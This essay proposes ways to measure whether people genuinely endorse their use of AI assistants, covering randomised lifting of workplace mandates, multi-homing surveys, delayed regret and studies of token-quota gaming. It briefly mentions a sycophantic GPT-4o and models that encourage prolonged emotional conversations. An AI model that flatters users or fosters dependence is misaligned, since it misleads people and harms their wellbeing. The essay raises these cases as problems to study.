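One product feature comes close to asking people whether they endorse how they use AI. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard, in beta since July, that shows people when they use Claude and what for, so that they can decide whether this fits their goals. It also asks what they would want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. Anthropic promises not to use the information for any other purpose, which protects users but also means that the dashboard produces no figure for how many people approve of their own use. The company could put similar questions to volunteers without breaking its promise.

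OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations showing heightened emotional attachment in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. At that rate, 1.2 billion weekly users would include 1.8 million such people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that very heavy users of ChatGPT reported more signs of dependence. A company should therefore be cautious about treating very heavy use as a sign of success.

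Another measure, which Anthropic staff helped to produce, is Sharma and colleagues' four-level scale of reliance on Claude. At the lowest level, a person treats AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it, and at the highest she can't get through her day without it. The scale would miss the clerk, who has no reason to tell his tool that he depends on it. In about one in 5,600 conversations (0.018 percent), Sharma and colleagues also found signs that a user had acted against her own values, such as an expression of regret. They regard such figures as a minimum, because they could detect regret only if the person expressed it in the same conversation.

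A company could bring all of these figures down to zero while many of its users worked under orders.

### Ten measures compared

The table starts with three familiar measures as a baseline. A recommendation score summarises how likely people say they are to recommend a product. The other seven measures are meant to detect captivity or endorsement.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | How someone could game it |
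|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether people stay | Whether they are free to leave | Make cancelling awkward |
| Daily use | How often people open the product | Orders, habit and whether the visits help | Send notifications, or make the product the default |
| Recommendation score | Whether people would steer others towards it | Whether they chose it themselves | Ask just after a pleasant conversation |
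| Use after an employer lifts an order | Use that depended on the order | Pressure from workload, colleagues and rivals | Lift the order only in the keenest teams |
| Staying once exit is easy | Users whom switching costs were holding | Staff whose employer picks the product | Offer an export file that no rival can read |
| Share of contented multi-homers | People who choose the product with a rival at hand | Whether they would rather need neither | Count a forgotten account as a rival in use |
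| Self-started against prompted use | Initiative | Quotas and habits, which also lead people to start unprompted | Open the assistant automatically and log it as the user's choice |
| Approval or regret some weeks later | Approval that survives the consequences | Mistakes that people never discover | Survey only those who are still active |
| Preference that nobody had the product | Collective traps | Whether people trust the product | Mention only its benefits in the question |
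| Checking at low and high stakes | Whether people take more care when errors matter | Whether they want the tool, and checks made elsewhere | Add a compulsory box saying "I have checked this" |

Researchers have tried versions of four of the seven measures on AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that lowered a compulsory AI quota without abolishing it. Sharma and colleagues looked for regret within conversations with AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents whether they would prefer that no student could use AI.

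The fourth measure is how much users' checking varies with the stakes. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 249,834 conversations with Claude by how serious a mistake would be and by what the user did with the output. Users accepted the output as it was in 21 percent of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13 percent of the highest-stakes ones. The high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long, at 12.4 turns against 6.5.

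These users seem to have been more careful when it mattered. If an employer found that staff changed as little in legal contracts as in lunch menus, haste or indifference would explain it better than well-judged trust. But a contract also differs from a menu in needing details that only the user knows. An employer would learn more by comparing similar documents, such as letters refunding $20 and letters refunding $20,000. Shao and colleagues point out that users may also edit an answer after copying it out of the chat. Their data came from consumer accounts, which probably include few people whose employer had ordered them to use Claude.

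Possible signs of genuine trust in an AI product include customers staying when they can easily leave, being content with it while also using rivals, and using it without being prompted. These measures are best treated as proposals, though companies may already track them privately. To test the first, a lab could give a random group of customers a working way to transfer to a rival and tell them about it. If a larger share of this group left than of a group without the offer, the difficulty of switching had been keeping those extra customers.

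A lab has to survey its users to measure multi-homing, because it can't see what they do elsewhere. Suppose 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users also used a rival in the past month, and 240 of those 300 are content with the assistant for the tasks they give it. Then at least 24 percent of all users are content and have a working alternative. The true share is probably higher, since someone who uses only one assistant may be just as free to switch. But the figure only covers the choice between assistants, and someone who is content with two of them may still wish her trade had never adopted AI.

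To separate use that people start themselves from use that the product prompts, a lab could hide its suggestions and pop-up buttons from a random group of users. Any use that disappeared would have depended on those features, but it wouldn't necessarily have been reluctant, because people may welcome a reminder.

Labs could easily measure delayed approval by showing consenting users one of their own exchanges a month later and asking whether they are glad they followed the advice. This would identify people who regretted a message only after closing the chat. Surveys that ask whether users would prefer a world without the product also need to ask why, since one person may want AI gone because competition forces her to use it and another because she fears it will replace her.

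### Lifting an order at random

Suppose a large company requires its office staff to use an AI assistant, and 95 percent of them do. It picks 800 of them at random and tells half that the assistant is optional for the next three months. At the end, 95 percent of those still required to use the assistant do so, compared with 60 percent of those given a choice.

Use fell by 35 percentage points, from 95 percent to 60 percent, so about 37 percent of it depended on the order. With 400 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from about 30 to 40 points. The company then asks the 240 released employees who kept using the AI whether, on reflection and knowing the alternatives, they approve of their own use. Suppose 75 percent do.

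| Released employees | Number | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on and approve | 180 | 45% |
| Carried on but don't approve | 60 | 15% |
| Stopped once the order ended | 140 | 35% |
| Had not used the assistant even under the order | 20 | 5% |

The company's usage report would have shown 95 percent adoption, but only 45 percent of the group use the assistant without being told to and approve of doing so.

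The 140 who stopped had been using the assistant because of the order, but not all of them were necessarily reluctant. Some, like the pilot, may think the rule is right, so the company should ask them whether they want the order reinstated. The 60 who carried on without approving are harder to explain. The order no longer applies, so perhaps their workload leaves them little choice, or they like the assistant but worry about how much they use it.

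Counting tasks as well as people would also help. Someone who used the assistant for 30 tasks a week under the order and now uses it for two still counts as a user in the table.

The 37 percent may understate how much of the use is captive, because the trial removes only one constraint. A released employee still works with colleagues who use AI, and she may continue using the assistant to keep up with them or to meet targets that assume its use.

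A larger trial could measure some of this remaining pressure. The company could release individual employees in some teams, everyone in others, and everyone in a third set where it also returns targets to their pre-AI level. Suppose use falls to 60 percent among employees released individually, 50 percent in the fully released teams, and 40 percent where targets are also lowered. Colleagues' use would then account for a further ten points and the targets for another ten. No employer can stop competitors from having AI, so to assess that pressure the company would have to ask people whether they would prefer that nobody had it.

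The trial can also err in the other direction if staff drop the assistant because they read the announcement as a hint that management has lost faith in it. Employers could reduce this risk by wording the announcement neutrally and running the trial long enough for people to miss the assistant and come back to it.

### A company that halved its quota

Gong and colleagues studied a medical device maker in China that unintentionally came close to running this trial. On 1 March 2025, the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production staff. Only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who fell short faced a warning and, for repeated failures, a fine of 200 yuan, roughly 2 percent of average monthly pay.

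By the end of June, 59.1 percent had used the assistant at least once, but few went beyond what the order required. Among staff who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Use more than doubled in the last working days of the month, as people hurried to reach the quota. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31 percent were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

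After complaints, headquarters lowered the quota to 100 in July in a memo that some branches took as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, some followed later, and 15 still enforced the old quota in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare staff in branches that had switched with staff in branches that hadn't.

The lower quota cut use by about 29 queries per person per month, or 30 percent of the average. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, on the researchers' estimate, though the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 to a rise of about six. Among sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see, monthly sales rose by 7 percent.

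Most of the use that disappeared had never involved reliance, since people don't act on answers to questions they paste in repeatedly to reach a quota. Even people who had tried the assistant before the order made fewer pointless queries once the quota fell. Willing users can pad their counts too, so a company can't identify reluctant staff by looking for padding.

The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, because local personnel offices influenced when each branch switched. Before the switch, though, the branches had similar staff and similar levels and trends of AI use. The sales figures come from only eight branches. The company also kept a quota of 100, and 11 percent of active users now submitted exactly that many, so some of the remaining use still depends on the order. Gong and colleagues worked from query logs, personnel records and sales figures, which can't show how many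 people approved of using the assistant.

### When people aim at the measure

American technology companies have had similar trouble with token counts. Munis (2026) reported that a Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use among the company's more than 85,000 staff, with titles such as "Token Legend" for the heaviest users. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and elsewhere were deliberately wasting tokens to reach usage figures that they treated as targets. Fortune (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard.

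The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a fashion for burning tokens had raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI before the fashion faded. A lab that took rising sales to business customers as evidence of growing trust would have been partly measuring a competition among those customers' staff to burn tokens.

Gizmodo reported that by September 2026 Meta had told engineers it would no longer use token counts and AI adoption dashboards in their evaluations. Other employers have kept such targets. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a November *Washington Post* report that some workplaces require employees to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms.

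Staff have less reason to game a randomised trial, because it produces one result for the whole group and no individual scores. An employee gains nothing by using the assistant more than she wants to, as long as her usage plays no part in her evaluation. But if the company pays managers for high voluntary use, they can make it clear that they expect their teams to volunteer, so the company would do better not to tie bonuses to the result.

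Labs can game these measures through their choice of definitions and survey dates. A product team that has to raise the share of contented multi-homers (satisfied users who also use a rival product) could count anyone who has ever opened a rival's website. A team that has to reduce regret could survey users the day after a conversation, before much has gone wrong. A lab can guard against this by fixing the definitions, survey wording and survey date before it collects any answers, and publishing them with the result.

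### Cost, disbelief and missing answers

If the assistant really does save time, staff who are no longer required to use it may stop and get less done. An employer that already plans to relax such a requirement can avoid most of this loss by drawing lots to decide which teams go first. The Chinese company's sales figures suggest that relaxing a quota need not hurt output.

A small firm would learn that the order mattered but not how much, because with 40 people in each group instead of 400, the drop of 35 points would have a confidence interval from roughly 18 to 52. Several firms could pool their results to narrow the interval. Some orders should stay in place, such as one requiring a hospital's staff to run prescriptions through a program that catches dangerous drug combinations. The hospital can still ask staff what they think of the program.

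**Staff may not believe that the choice is free.** They have reason to doubt it if their company has recently dismissed people for not using AI. They may also wonder what else the company will do with the data. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) describes how Meta began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens in April 2026 to train its AI systems. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and the company had scaled it back by June.

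Employees who don't believe they are free to stop using the assistant may keep using it reluctantly, and their use will look willing. Suppose 100 of the 400 released employees suspect the offer is a trap, and 95 of them keep using the assistant. The other 300 believe the offer, and 145 of them keep using it. Overall use is still 60 percent, but among those who believe the offer it is only 48 percent. The two groups may differ in other ways, so use wouldn't necessarily be 48 percent if everybody believed the offer. To get a better estimate, the company could give a random half of the released staff a stronger guarantee, such as a signed promise that managers will never see who stopped, and check whether use falls further.

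**People may not answer.** In the trial above, all 240 employees who carried on said whether they approved. Suppose only 160 had answered, and 120 of them approved. The approval rate would still be 75 percent, but the company wouldn't know what the other 80 thought. The share of the 400 who are free and approving users could be anywhere from 30 percent, if all 80 disapprove, to 50 percent, if they all approve. The company should report that range, or pay some of the 80 for their time to find out what they think.

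This problem is worse for labs, because the people who most regret using a product may have deleted their accounts, and a survey inside the product can't reach them. A lab could instead recruit a panel of new users and pay them to answer questions for a year, whether or not they keep using the product.

### Who should measure

No single party can collect all seven measures. An employer can lift its own order to use AI, but a lab can't do that for its customers. The lab can change its export tool or hide its prompts for a random group of users. An outside pollster can, without any company's permission, ask people about every assistant they use and whether they would prefer a world without any of them.

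Internal measurement is the quickest method and gives the company the most detail. But a lab has an obvious interest in good results, and so does an executive who bought 10,000 licences. Companies do sometimes publish unfavourable results. OpenAI published an account of its mistake with the flattering GPT-4o, and Anthropic staff published the finding that people gave high ratings to conversations that might harm them. But these disclosures were voluntary, and readers can't know what other results the companies have withheld.

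Labs could let outside researchers study users' conversations without seeing them, as Anthropic did for the study by Shao and colleagues. The Stanford researchers chose the questions, Anthropic ran its analysis tool on the conversations, and the researchers received summaries of groups of conversations. They state that the conclusions are theirs alone. This arrangement protects users' privacy and lets outsiders ask questions that a lab might not.

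It also leaves the outside researchers dependent on the lab. Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 percent of the total, before it shared the results. The researchers could not check how the language model had sorted individual conversations. They had tested each category on ten conversations from a public collection. The model's labels at first matched theirs 56 percent of the time, and they rewrote the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Because those same examples guided the rewriting, the match is weak evidence that the model sorted a quarter of a million other conversations accurately. A stricter audit would let an outside researcher label a fresh random sample under supervision at the lab.

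Outsiders can also test a model without any usage data, and a lab can't withhold their results. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scored models on how they treat the people they talk to. The models did relatively poorly on several criteria, including giving information in a way that leaves the decision to the user and not encouraging people to prolong an emotional conversation. But the test covers a model's behaviour and not its users' circumstances, so a model could score perfectly and still be the tool that the clerk has to use. The benchmark also tests models through the interface for software developers, so it leaves out the special modes for learners or children that some products offer.

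Publication lets customers compare products and gives labs a reason to improve them, but it also encourages labs to target the measure itself. Publishing several measures together reduces this harm. For example, if a lab raised retention by making its product harder to leave, more people would leave whenever it tested an easy exit. A useful report would give the exact questions, who received them, how many answered and what share of accounts belonged to employers, since a single approval rate that combined hobbyists with employees required to use the product would not describe either group accurately.

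Employers have less reason than labs to publish their results, but the staff who took part should see them. A workers' council or a university could hold the individual answers and pass on only totals for groups of 50 or more. Managers would learn how many people would rather work without the assistant, but not who they are.
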